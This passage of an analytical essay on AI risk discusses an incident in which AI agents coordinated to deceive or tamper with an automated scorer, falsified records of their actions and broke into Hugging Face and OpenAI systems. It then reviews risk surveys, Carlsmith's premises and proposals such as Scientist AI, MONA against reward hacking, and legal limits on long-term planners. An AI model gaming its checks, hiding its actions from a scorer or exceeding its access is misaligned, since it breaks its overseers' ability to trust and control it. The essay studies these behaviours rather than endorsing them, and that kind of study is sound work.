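3. The agents soon worked out how to produce the required proof without doing the tasks. But they believed that the automated scorer would also check how they had obtained it.
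4. They therefore began looking for ways to deceive the scorer, or interfere with it, that would work for all of them.
5. On 11 July, about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, where they hoped to find information about how the scorer worked.
6. Many of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July. Hugging Face cut off the rest on 13 July.

The agents spent days trying to get around a check that, as far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never switched on. They could have submitted their proof and passed. By 13 July they still hadn't found a general way past the scorer.

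OpenAI first reported that the agents broke in to steal benchmark solutions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR concluded that learning how the scorer worked seemed to be the more important motive, since many agents were already confident their tasks had no solution.

About 95 percent of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI called a "highly-persistent internal model" and didn't intend to release. About 5 percent ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents also divided up the work. One sent hundreds of assignments to others, which often passed on parts of the work. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received assignments that traced back to this coordinator. Coordination sometimes broke down into conflict, but the group still achieved things that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have.

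Of 533 agents already active on the message board when the attack began, more than 90 percent quickly joined in. They recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their assigned task. At least one agent declined because it considered the activity malicious, according to a passage that a reader highlighted in the discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*.

The agents behaved very consistently. If they were meant to stay out of the attack, fewer than 10 percent of these 533 agents passed. Calculated as for a single pass-or-fail test, their error-incoherence was below 0.1, so nearly all of the error was bias. But the agents read the same messages and gave each other instructions, so they weren't independent attempts, and some may have joined only because others had. A fairer test would put many separate agents in the same situation and count how many attacked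 without any encouragement.

The breach also differs from the tasks that Hägele and colleagues chose, which had reachable targets. An agent with an impossible ExploitGym task could pass only by cheating. The researchers had warned that consistent errors might dominate when developers reward the wrong thing, and the breach fits that warning better than the picture of an AI distracted by poetry.

### A long-term goal, or persistence?

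The simplest explanation is that the agents were trying very hard to pass a test. A reader of Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* gave roughly this explanation, suggesting that communicating, hiding information and influencing the evaluator can all help a system that is determined to complete its task. Ajeya Cotra, who wrote the post and was one of the investigators, called the incident a major warning shot.

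Much of the evidence supports this explanation. The group's largest projects were all attempts to get a passing score. Some agents tried to falsify records of their actions, but wherever METR could see their reasons, they were trying to fool the automated scorer, not people. They made no apparent effort to disguise their written reasoning, which investigators later read. An AI with a secret plan lasting years would presumably have been more careful, although the agents seem to have assumed that the scorer wouldn't look at their reasoning.

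However, concern for their own scores doesn't explain some of what these agents did. Several volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks but might provide information for the group. Some arranged for information to reach the others after they themselves had submitted their work and stopped running, so they were acting for the sake of something that would happen after their own part was over.

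The sacrifice may have been smaller than it looks. Recruiters sought out agents that had little of their working budget left, and told some that they had nothing to lose because they had already seen the answer in a way that would disqualify them. METR found that agents were generally inclined to help their peers, and one researcher at OpenAI pointed out that they had been trained to collaborate in certain cases. They may have been trying to be helpful, but to the wrong agents, by treating requests on the message board as instructions.

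The group's aim outlasted some of its members. The agent that started the message board was working on an impossible task, and about ten hours later another agent with the same task arrived, took over its research and became the main coordinator. A new agent didn't need a long-term goal to continue the project, because the goal was already written on the board.

Even so, the agents' goal was to pass a test within days. The breach is therefore weak evidence that AI systems have long-term goals, but much stronger evidence for instrumental convergence, because control of other people's computers was useful even for a short-term goal. In trying to pass, the agents broke into another company's servers and gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own systems.

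Experimenters could check whether similar agents are only persistent or have a goal of their own by telling them halfway through that the test was cancelled, or that everyone had passed. Agents that were only trying to complete an assigned task should stop. If they carried on, or tried to prevent the cancellation, the Misspecified Goal argument would describe them much better. METR couldn't try this with the main model because OpenAI had deactivated it. The investigation also didn't cover how the behaviour had arisen in training, or whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances.

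The investigators relied heavily on AI for what they did learn. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so they analysed them with GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. They found that it often accepted the attacking agents' point of view uncritically, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them. OpenAI also decided which non-public details METR could publish, although METR said the redactions omitted nothing important to its conclusions except where noted. One critic, commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, argued that the terms were too restrictive for OpenAI to take full credit for an independent investigation.

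The investigation covered only the period up to 13 July. OpenAI has said that agents had used unauthorised message boards in training since May, and that they compromised more of its infrastructure between 13 and 19 July. METR had no transcripts from that week, so it could not check whether those agents were still trying to pass ExploitGym, which would have been important evidence of how long their goals lasted.

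## How much of the overall concern rests on goal-directed AI?

If new evidence showed that agents like those in the Hugging Face breach have goals reaching years ahead, people who worry about AI would have reason to worry more. How much more depends on how much of their worry comes from goal-directed AI. The most direct evidence on that share is a survey from August 2020, when GPT-3 was new and nobody had built agents like these.

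### What AI risk researchers thought in 2020

In *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021), Clarke, Carlier and Schuett asked 135 researchers in AI safety and governance to suppose that AI had already caused an existential catastrophe, and to estimate how likely it was that each of five scenarios, or some other one, was responsible. Most of the researchers worked at leading organisations such as MIRI and AI Impacts, and 75 replied. Their answers therefore show how likely they thought the scenarios were relative to each other, but not how likely they thought a catastrophe was.

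| Scenario | What happens | Does it need AI with long-term goals? |
|---|---|---|
| "Superintelligence" | A single AI with hostile goals quickly becomes able to dominate the world | Yes |
| Influence-seeking AI | Developers accidentally train many AI systems to seek influence, and the systems later fail catastrophically | Yes, in its most dangerous form |
| Easy-to-measure goals | AI pursues what people can measure instead of what they care about | No |
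| War | Developments in AI make a war between humans catastrophic | No |
| Misuse | People deliberately use AI to cause a catastrophe outside such a war | No |
| Other | Anything else | Sometimes |

The second and third scenarios are the two stories that Christiano told in *What failure looks like*.

The median answer was between 10 and 12.5 percent for each of the five named scenarios, and 20 percent for "other". The means were between 15 and 18 percent for the named scenarios, and 25 percent for "other". The means add up to slightly more than 100 percent, but if we scale them down to total 100, the two scenarios that need AI with long-term goals account for roughly 30 percent. If every "other" scenario needed such an AI too, the share would be a little over half. At least a few of the "other" scenarios did, since some respondents described variations on the named misaligned AI scenarios.

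The median respondent gave 50 percent to the first three scenarios together. That total includes the scenario about easy-to-measure goals, so it isn't the share that depends on goal-directed AI.

Respondents disagreed widely around these averages. For every scenario, at least one respondent gave a probability of 70 percent or more, while 64 percent of respondents gave 10 percent or less to at least three scenarios. So a proof that AI would never have long-term goals might have removed most of one researcher's worry and hardly any of another's. Few respondents were sure of their answers. Their median confidence was 2 on a scale from 0 (chosen at random) to 6 (as certain as the odds for a fair die).

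The questions had problems too. Clarke and colleagues meant to include catastrophes that better AI could have prevented, such as a nuclear war in 2050 that an aligned AI would have stopped, but they didn't make this clear. One respondent remembered being unsure whether to count such cases. Clarke and colleagues also acknowledged that they had trouble keeping the scenarios separate, and said they would do many things differently another time.

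### Later surveys and polls

The best-known surveys since then are larger, but their headline figures don't separate the scenarios. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at major AI conferences and in journals, and newspapers reported that these researchers saw a 5 percent chance of AI wiping out humanity. AI Impacts gives the median as 5 to 10 percent, depending on the question. A researcher who answers "5 percent" may be thinking of a machine that escapes human control, an engineered virus, or both.

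Survey results also depend on who answers. *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* reports that in a survey from 2012 to 2014, people in speculative fields such as the philosophy of AI put the chance of an existential catastrophe at around 20 percent, while people in ordinary technical research put it at around 7 percent. People who think the question is silly may not reply.

The Forecasting Research Institute looked for the questions whose answers would most change people's minds about AI risk. It reported in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* that, for people already concerned about AI, these were mostly about alignment and alignment research. For sceptics, they were about the development of lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power in harmful ways. The Hugging Face breach looks much like the demonstrations the sceptics had in mind, so some of them may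 now be more worried about goal-directed AI.

AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* gives a rough idea of how varied the reasons for concern have become. Only two of the ten clearly depend on AI having goals of its own: that competent AI agents will pursue goals incompatible with human welfare, and that AI will dominate humans as humans dominate other animals. This doesn't mean that goal-directed AI accounts for a fifth of the risk, because some of the arguments describe the same catastrophe in different terms, and one is that experts are worried.

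A poll attached to the LessWrong version of *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* asked readers what probability of catastrophe they would give after reading an argument. It did not ask how many times more likely each argument made a catastrophe, because the arguments overlap. Suppose a reader starts at 2 percent, or odds of 1 to 49, and reads two arguments that would each double the odds on their own. If the arguments are independent, the odds become 4 to 49, or about 7.5 percent. If the second only restates the first, they rise only to 2 to 49, or about 3.9 percent.

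In *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, Nathan Young and a colleague tested the arguments by surveying around 570 Americans over four rounds, with 500 in the main round. Participants estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause human extinction or substantial disempowerment, read one argument, and then estimated it again. In the main round, 20 percent raised their estimate, 15 percent lowered it, and the average rose by about 1.3 percentage points.

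The arguments that raised estimates most were about ordinary human processes getting out of hand, for example because AI gives some people far more power or speeds up the invention of dangerous tools. Arguments about bad new agents came next. This order is weak evidence that the public is less worried about goal-directed AI than about what people will do with AI. Each argument had about 45 participants in the main round, and participants rated a control argument, that AI might contribute substantially to making music, the third most compelling of the eleven.

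### Adding up the routes

The total risk of catastrophe depends on how the routes to it affect each other, as well as on how likely each one is. Suppose goal-directed AI has an 8 percent chance of causing a catastrophe and everything else has a 4 percent chance. If the two are independent, the chance of escaping both is 0.92 × 0.96, or 88.3 percent, so the total risk is 11.7 percent. The first three rows below keep the routes independent and change only the risk from goal-directed AI. In the last two, the same change in outlook affects both risks. All the figures are invented.

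| | Goal-directed AI | Everything else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 8% | 4% | 11.7% |
| Risk from goal-directed AI halves | 4% | 4% | 7.8% |
| Risk from goal-directed AI disappears | 0% | 4% | 4.0% |
| AI is more obedient than expected | 4% | 6% | 9.8% |
| AI is less capable than expected | 4% | 2% | 5.9% |

The risk from goal-directed AI is halved in three of these rows, but their totals range from 5.9 to 9.8 percent. Someone who expects AI to follow instructions has reason to worry less about AI seizing power and more about a dictator using it to seize power, while someone who expects AI's capabilities to stay limited can worry less about both.

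The routes may also share a cause. Suppose there is a one in five chance that countries race to build advanced AI and neglect safety. In a race, goal-directed AI has a 32 percent chance of causing a catastrophe and everything else has a 16 percent chance. Without a race, the chances are 2 and 1 percent. The overall chances are still 8 percent for goal-directed AI and 4 percent for everything else, and the total is about 11 percent, much as before.

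But the total is now an average of the risk in a race, which is 43 percent, and the risk without one, which is 3 percent. Preventing the race would therefore reduce the total to 3 percent, while eliminating all the danger from goal-directed AI would reduce it to 4 percent. In this example, preventing the race reduces the risk more, even though goal-directed AI causes most of the catastrophes.

### Carlsmith's six premises

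Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, assigned probabilities to the steps of an argument about AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or hacking. They make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. They also represent, with reasonable accuracy, what gaining power over people would achieve. AlphaGo has the second property but not the third, because it represents only the Go board.

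His argument has six premises about what will happen by 2070, and he estimated the probability of each on the assumption that the earlier ones are true. Good Judgment, a forecasting company, later put the same premises to superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting events. Carlsmith (2023), in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, reported their estimates:

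| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 80% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% |
| 3. Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that do but still look attractive to use | 40% | 58% |
| 4. Some systems in use seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
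| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5% |
| 6. That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| Overall estimate | about 5% | 1% |

Carlsmith's six figures multiply to 5.1 percent. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10 percent but didn't give new values for the six figures, so any recalculation has to start from the old ones.

Doubts about goal-directed AI apply most obviously to premise 2. Carlsmith gave it 80 percent, mainly because planning and an understanding of power seem useful for many things people want done. He was wary of this reasoning because people have often been wrong to assume that an AI must do a task the way humans do. Halving his figure to 40 percent lowers the product to 2.6 percent, and reducing it to 20 percent lowers the product to 1.3 percent. Raising it to 100 percent would increase the product only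 to 6.4 percent.

Halving the probability of premise 2 may not halve the risk, though, because somebody might build such systems without strong incentives, perhaps out of scientific curiosity. Carlsmith also gave a shorter version of his argument without premise 2, in which he lowered the chance that premise 3 holds from 40 percent to 35. For the two versions to agree, premise 3 must have a 15 percent chance of holding when the incentives are weak. If we then halve the chance of strong incentives and change nothing else, the shorter version's total falls from 4.6 to 3.3 percent, a drop of less than a third.

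Premise 2 also doesn't mention long-term goals, and Carlsmith explicitly avoided assuming that the systems' objectives would be long-term. How far ahead a system plans matters in premises 3 and 4, because it affects whether the system has reason to pretend to be safe and how much damage it may do. Somebody who expects AI to plan, but not for the distant future, should therefore keep the probability of premise 2 and lower those of premises 3 and 4. If those are lowered to 30 percent and 50 percent, the product of all six probabilities is 3.0 percent.

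The superforecasters were more confident than Carlsmith that people would have reason to build these systems, but still gave a much lower total. They mostly disagreed with him about how much damage the systems would do and whether people could contain it. The earlier reviewers of his report also disagreed widely about the total, with figures from 0.00002 percent to more than 77 percent, but of the eleven who gave a figure for premise 2, only Thorstad went below 50 percent. So among people who have gone through this argument in detail, doubts about whether anyone will build planning systems explain rather little of the disagreement.

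Multiplying the probabilities of several premises can give a total that is too low. The superforecasters' six figures multiply to about 0.2 percent, a fifth of the total they gave when asked for it directly. In *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Lifland complained that Carlsmith had asked what must go wrong for a catastrophe to happen, when he could have asked what must go right for people to reach lasting safety. If catastrophe requires six things, someone reluctant to put any claim above 80 percent will give it a probability of at most 26 percent. If safety requires three things, the same person will give safety at most 51 percent, which makes catastrophe at least 49 percent likely.

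The number of premises in an argument for concern about AI also affects how important goal-directed behaviour appears. *AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen and Goldstein, uses only two: AI will become extremely powerful, and if it does, it will destroy humanity. Neither premise is about goals, but someone who doubts that AI will have them can still assign the second a lower probability.

None of these calculations covers all the risk from AI. Carlsmith left out catastrophes in which AI empowers the wrong people, and ones in which misaligned AI does damage without seeking power.

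### When the reasons change but the conclusion doesn't

The variety of arguments might itself be a reason for suspicion. In *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety*, Ngo warned that if a field keeps its conclusion while its reasons change, its members may be engaged in motivated thinking, especially if they consider the conclusion socially important. More arguments usually make a claim more likely, but he thought their quality mattered much more than their number, since weak arguments are easy to invent.

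The arguments for concern about AI have changed. In *A shift in arguments for AI risk*, Adamczewski (2019) traced the early case, above all in Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, to the combination of two ideas, that people might fail to align AI and that its capabilities would jump suddenly. The case depended heavily on the jump. Without it, people would probably see weaker systems try to deceive them and fail, and could learn from those mistakes. A single system would also find it harder to get far enough ahead of all the others to take over.

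Christiano and Grace later dropped the assumption of a sudden jump but still expected misaligned AI to push human values aside. Other researchers described dangers that didn't depend on alignment, such as misuse and war between great powers. Adamczewski thought that these newer arguments were generally less detailed, and that the dangers unrelated to alignment were rarely existential in scale.

Ben Garfinkel also questioned the early case. *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), an interview with him, covers the "brain in a box" picture, in which one extremely capable AI suddenly appears in a world otherwise much like today's, and what follows if progress is smoother. When he later reviewed Carlsmith's argument, he gave the premise about incentives 80 percent, as Carlsmith had, but gave premise 3 only 15 percent, partly because he thought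 developers might find it easy in practice to select systems that don't seek power. His overall estimate was 0.4 percent. He was also wary of relying on the notion of an AI's "objectives", which is closer to Shah's complaint.

Ngo credited Beth Barnes, another researcher, with a comparison that makes the changing arguments look less suspicious. Before anyone had built a nuclear weapon, people could have worried about at least four things:

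- somebody might use the weapons deliberately
- they might go off by accident
- the chain reaction might be much larger than expected
- they might destabilise politics within or between countries

Barnes and Ngo compare AI safety researchers in 2019 to an imagined anti-nuclear movement in the 1930s, which might have been just as divided over its reasons and still have been right to worry. The comparison shows that a sound concern can have many different arguments behind it. But they chose a technology that did turn out to be dangerous, and people who feared something harmless could also have produced four arguments, so the comparison doesn't show that concerns with many arguments are usually sound.

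In the discussion that followed, Wei Dai denied that the early researchers had simply replaced their reasons. He said many of the supposedly new arguments had been around from the start, but people hadn't written them up clearly. Ngo accepted that some of the change could be in emphasis. He said newcomers might also have brought different views, or the original proponents might have changed their minds, and he counted these last two possibilities as weak evidence against the importance of AI safety. Dai answered that any important field would see some shifts like these, so they count as evidence only if there are more of them than expected.

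Suppose there is a 60 percent chance that a field's arguments would shift this much if its concern were sound, and an 80 percent chance if it were not. Someone who began 50 percent confident that the concern was sound should then drop to about 43 percent. If both chances were 60 percent, the shift should not change their confidence. Nobody has good figures for either chance, but a modest drop seems about right. A large drop would require evidence that people adopt new arguments only after the old ones fail.

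In the 2020 survey, 69 percent of respondents had lowered their estimate for the "Superintelligence" scenario since entering the field. Clarke and colleagues cautioned that these respondents might simply have come to expect other disasters to happen first. The survey also missed anyone who had lost interest and left the field, so it can't show how often people leave when an argument for concern weakens. Carlsmith agreed that some arguments had shifted, but said that his own basic reason for concern, that powerful artificial agents with bad objectives might disempower people, had stayed much the same.

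Adamczewski wanted people to say which argument motivates them. One commenter, who worked on alignment, was most moved by the argument that AI will have a large effect and that it is worth some effort to make that effect a good one. They regarded misaligned AI, without a sudden jump, as a particularly important case, but expected people to deal with it if it arose. For somebody with this view, evidence that AI won't have long-term goals would weaken one important example but not the main argument. Another commenter pointed out that many people who worry about a sudden jump probably think it is unlikely, just not unlikely enough to ignore. Showing that the jump has less than an even chance wouldn't do much to change their minds.

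### The largest risk may not be the best one to work on

How much attention a danger deserves also depends on how many people already work on it and whether more would help. Suppose 1,000 people work on an 8 percent risk and 100 work on a 4 percent risk, and that doubling either workforce would remove a tenth of the corresponding risk. Adding 1,000 people to the first group would then remove 0.8 percentage points of risk, while adding 100 to the second would remove 0.4 points. Each person added to the second group would reduce risk five times as much, on average, even though that risk is half as large.

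But if doubling the second group removed only a hundredth of the risk, each person added to it would do half as much good as one added to the first group. Garfinkel's point about the industrial revolution therefore applies to each route separately.

The 2020 survey suggests an imbalance of this kind. Respondents gave the five named scenarios similar probabilities, but Clarke and colleagues noted that "Superintelligence" had received far more scrutiny than the rest. Most of the respondents' "other" scenarios had no public account. Clarke and colleagues thought studying the neglected scenarios would bring easy gains, though they admitted that the continuing disagreement might mean progress was difficult.

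## What follows for safety research and policy?

Rohin Shah concluded from his criticism of coherence arguments that if AI will have goals because people choose to build it that way, they could build something else that does the same work. If every superintelligent AI had to pursue a goal as a matter of mathematics, people could only try to give it a good one. Shah still thought goal-directed AI was the likely default, so he wanted researchers to look for alternatives that would be about as useful.

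One of Shah's candidates was an AI with common sense, which would interpret requests in ordinary language the way a sensible person would. It wouldn't stop its user from giving it a new task, because it would know that the user doesn't want to be stopped. Shah suggested that such an AI could learn to follow human norms, which most people pick up very accurately and which are probably easier to infer than human values. He wanted common sense to be part of how the system reasons, rather than a "follow the norms" objective inserted into a system that maximises any function it is given, since developers could get that objective slightly wrong too. He admitted that he didn't know how to build such an AI.

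*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* similarly recommends building AI that follows instructions safely and mostly lacks motivations that concern long-term outcomes. The important motivations would be those that lead the AI to reject rogue actions in themselves. An AI that refuses to break into other people's computers, whatever it might gain, can be wrong about many other things without becoming dangerous.

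Other researchers have made more specific proposals. One group wants to build AI without goals, another has tried to keep an AI's goals short-term during training, and a third would restrict by law AI systems that plan over the long term.

### An AI that predicts without acting

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded the non-profit LawZero to build what he calls a "Scientist AI" (Booth, 2025, *Most-Cited Computer Expert Wants to Make AI More Trustworthy*). In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue that an AI can be a dangerous agent only if it has intelligence, goals, and ways of affecting the world. The Scientist AI would have as much intelligence as possible but no goals, and it could affect the world only by answering questions. They think that removing either its goals or its ways of affecting the world should be enough, but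 they restrict both in case one restriction fails.

The design has two parts. A world model proposes theories that would explain the available data, and an inference machine uses those theories to answer questions. Its answers are probabilities, for example that a drug will work or that an action will cause harm. To answer, it goes through these steps:

1. Give each theory a starting weight that halves with every extra bit needed to write the theory down, so that simpler theories count for more.
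2. Multiply that weight by the probability the theory gives to the data.
3. Scale the weights so that they add up to 1.
4. Ask what each theory predicts, and average the predictions using these weights.

Suppose two theories explain the data equally well, but one takes two more bits to write down. The simpler theory gets a weight of 0.8 and the other gets 0.2. If the simpler theory gives an action a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster and the other gives it 50 percent, the weighted average is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 50, or 10.8 percent. A system that relied only on the more likely theory would report 1 percent and might let the action go ahead.

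Bengio and colleagues separate the world model from the inference machine because describing how something works can be much easier than answering questions about it. For example, the rules of Go fit on a page, but playing well takes a large neural network. Once the world model has good theories, it can generate as many practice examples as computing power allows, so the inference machine needs less real data. Each question also has only one correct probability, given the data and the starting weights. More computing power should therefore bring the answers closer to that probability, whereas it may make an agent better at cheating.

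In practice, nobody can go through every theory, so neural networks would have to approximate the calculation. Bengio and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that the methods they favour had been used only for short theories in particular fields. They also planned a quicker, less ambitious version that would adapt an existing model to estimate whether another AI's actions were dangerous.

### The argument that it would be safe

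A system that only predicts could still learn to influence people. If developers deployed several versions and kept the one whose forecasts were most accurate, they might unknowingly select one that made its own forecasts come true, for example by predicting a bank's failure and thereby starting a run on it.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, try to rule this out with what they call consequence-invariant training. Developers train the predictor on a fixed set of data, and never reward it or choose between versions of it based on what happened after people used its answers. The predictor may still forecast the effects of its own answers. In the discussion of Shah's essay, Steven Byrnes instead suggested an AI that never considers those effects, and so can't plan to deceive anyone.

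The training data also need preparation. An ordinary language model trained on the sentence "I must not let them switch me off" learns to produce sentences like it. The Scientist AI would instead receive a record of who wrote those words and when, and would try to explain why that person wrote them. It would treat the claim that something is true separately from the claim that somebody said it.

Finally, a guardrail checks each answer before anyone sees it. It compares the odds of harm if the system answers with the odds if it doesn't. If the chance of harm is 5 percent with the answer and 1 percent without it, the odds are about 5.2 times as high with the answer. A guardrail with a limit of three times would withhold it.

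Bengio and colleagues then prove a bound on the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor:

P(dangerous) ≤ *C* × *R*.

*R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group when all the predictors that training could start from are grouped by how well they fit the training target. *C* is the most that training could multiply that share. If *R* is one in a billion and *C* is 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million.

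They expect *R* to be tiny because the harms they have in mind would take many coordinated errors. The predictor would have to label a series of dangerous steps as safe and keep its answers consistent. If a plan needed 20 such errors, each with an independent 1 in 10 chance, the chance of all 20 would be 1 in 10²⁰. They expect *C* to be small because the training never rewards harmful results, so it could favour dangerous predictors only by accident.

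The proof is simple, but its conclusion depends almost entirely on whether *C* and *R* are small. A hidden goal could produce all 20 errors at once, so they wouldn't be independent. Bengio and colleagues reply that predictors with such a goal would still be rare and that nothing in training would select for them. But to forecast people's behaviour well, a predictor must work out what someone with a given goal would do. If a small change would let it use that ability to pursue a goal of its own, *C* could be large. Bengio and colleagues argue that this is unlikely but haven't measured it, and they propose experiments to test their assumptions.

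LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) claims that this design involves no trade-off between accuracy and safety. That may be true of the predictor, but withholding answers makes the whole system less useful, especially in subjects such as virology where good and harmful uses overlap.

As of July 2026, Bengio and colleagues had specified what the data preparation step must achieve, but hadn't provided a complete algorithm for this important part of the design. That month LawZero (2026) announced that the chip company NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and testing the core components at scale. In LawZero's experiments, existing language models could often identify exactly where researchers had disturbed their internal activity. Some of these disturbances resemble a technique that developers use only in training, so a model might be able to detect that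 it is in training without any clue in the text. This would make it easier for a model to behave well only while developers were still correcting it.

### What a system without goals leaves unsolved

The 2026 safety argument covers only hidden goals in the predictor. It doesn't cover errors that don't come from such goals, deliberate misuse, agents that people build on top of the predictor, interactions between several predictors, or data chosen to mislead the system.

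Misuse is probably the largest of these gaps. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues warned that someone could use a Scientist AI to design biological weapons or tailor propaganda to influence an election. They want a second copy of the system to check questions and answers for danger. This could stop an ordinary user, but not a government or company that controls both copies and can change how much danger the check allows.

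A user could also make the predictor, like any service that answers questions, part of an agent by writing a program that repeatedly asks it what to do next and carries out the answers. Shah made the same point about systems that only prove or disprove statements.

The goal would come from the user, so the predictor would have no reason to resist when the user stopped the program. But the program might resist on the user's behalf. If it queries the predictor about what a determined person would do to avoid being stopped, an honest and accurate predictor will give a good answer. Bengio and colleagues therefore say that technical measures need support from laws and international treaties.

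### Shorter goals in training

In *MONA* (2025), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a less drastic change. The name stands for "myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action for rewards that arrive many steps later, so a system can learn to do something that looks harmless now but makes it easier to cheat later. MONA credits an action only for its immediate reward and for an overseer's rating of whether it seems a good idea for the future, so the system learns nothing from how its plans turn out.

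Suppose an AI first writes tests for a computer program and then writes the program. In this example, with invented figures, the program will pass thorough tests 60 percent of the time and very easy ones every time:

| | Thorough tests | Easy tests |
|---|---|---|
| Later reward for passing | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Overseer's rating of the tests | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Credit under ordinary training | 0.6 | 1.0 |
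| Credit under MONA | 0.8 | 0.2 |

MONA teaches the AI to write thorough tests, whereas ordinary training teaches it to write easy ones. Easy tests look worse to the overseer, even one who has never thought about this way of cheating.

This was one of three settings where Farquhar and colleagues compared the methods. In the second, a language model prepared loan applications and then decided on them, and could cheat by passing along information it was supposed to leave out. In the third, an agent in a simulated grid pushed boxes into a hole while a camera watched, and could earn extra reward by blocking the camera. Ordinary training led to cheating in all three settings, and MONA prevented it. Agents trained with MONA often received less of the reward the designers had specified, but did better at what the designers wanted.

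These tests were small. Two of the settings had only two steps, whereas recent models can finish tasks that take a person a week. The method also loses good plans along with bad ones if the overseer can't see their value. In Go, an overseer who rated each move separately might have marked down AlphaGo's surprising 37th move. This loss is likely to be greatest on tasks where people most want AI to find something they would have missed, unless the overseer has capable AI to help with the ratings.

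MONA doesn't prevent cheating within a single step either. If a step is an hour of independent work, the AI can do a lot of damage in that time, so developers have to decide how often an overseer checks it. The AI may also learn to make its actions look good to the overseer. Wei Dai raised this worry about Paul Christiano's earlier proposal for an AI that picks the action a person would rate most highly. An AI that searches hard for high ratings could find strange actions that people rate highly by mistake, which an AI that copied people would be less likely to try. A model trained with MONA could also serve a malicious user as faithfully as any other model, since the method only changes how it learns to plan.

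### A law against long-term planners

Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, including Bengio and Stuart Russell, proposed legal limits on "long-term planning agents" in *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Science, 2024). They defined these as systems designed to make plans and to prefer those they expect to do more for a given goal over a long time. They wanted governments to stop developers from building any that are capable enough to be dangerous, and to strictly control the resources needed to build them.

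They preferred a ban to testing each agent because they thought tests couldn't show that a very capable planner was safe. A planner that recognised the test could behave well until it was over, while one that didn't might do serious harm during it. This reasoning assumes that the Misspecified Goal argument is almost entirely right, so anyone who doubts that argument will find the ban harder to justify.

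The definition would also be difficult to apply. Legislators would have to specify how long "long-term" is, but as power becomes easier to get, an agent doesn't need to look as far ahead to benefit from it, so a limit that was safe for one generation of AI could be too long for the next.

METR's task horizon measures how much work a system can finish. Regulators might want to use it because it is a number, but they could then ban a capable assistant that stops whenever its user asks and allow a weaker system with a goal for the next decade. Even a rule that perfectly defined long-term goal-directed behaviour would not cover misuse, and a firm with its own ten-year goal could avoid the rule by using AI that plans one day at a time.

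California and the European Union use tests other than long-term planning to decide when their AI rules apply. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes helping to make biological and other weapons of mass destruction, serious cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, and models that evade their developers' control. The EU's AI Act, whose rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Officials can also consider a model's autonomy.

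Computing power is a crude measure of danger, but it's easier to check than a model's goals. A law based on it also covers capable models that have no goals, which is useful to anyone worried about misuse. But it gives developers no particular reason to choose a Scientist AI over an agent of the same size.

### Would anyone choose the safer system?

One reader of Shah's work thought that building AI without goals was the easier half of the problem, because other people would still have an incentive to build AI with goals. Bengio and colleagues say that competition between companies and countries favours more autonomous systems. They add that some people may deliberately give AI a desire to preserve itself, because they want it to seem more human or would be happy to see it replace humanity.

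In response to a similar objection, Shah argued that a system with a real chance of causing a catastrophe is less efficient than it seems. If people could convince developers of the danger, the alternatives wouldn't have to match everything a goal-directed system can do. He recognised that developers might still underestimate the risk or feel forced to race.

A developer can understand the risk and still have a reason to take it. Suppose an agent earns its developer 100 units a year and a safer system earns 80, but the agent also has a 1 percent chance each year of causing 5,000 units of damage. The expected damage is 50 units a year, so society would be better off with the safer system. But if the developer would go bankrupt after losing 200 units, its own expected loss is only 2. It therefore expects to make 98 from the agent and 80 from the safer system, so it builds the agent. Compulsory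 insurance against the full damage would change that decision, if insurers were willing to provide it. A ban that also applied to competitors would change it too. Bengio and colleagues hope that countries will find it easier to agree on such rules if safer AI can provide many of the same benefits.

The critic of Shah who wanted AI to protect the world from hostile AI also objected that systems that learn to plan by predicting people may need much more computing power than systems that plan directly. On this view, the predictors will arrive too late if a hostile planner becomes able to seize power before they are good enough to help design a defence. Even if they arrive first, people have to finish the defence before anyone releases a hostile planner. The predictors must also hold back when they aren't confident, while an attacker can act on a plan with a 60 percent chance of working.

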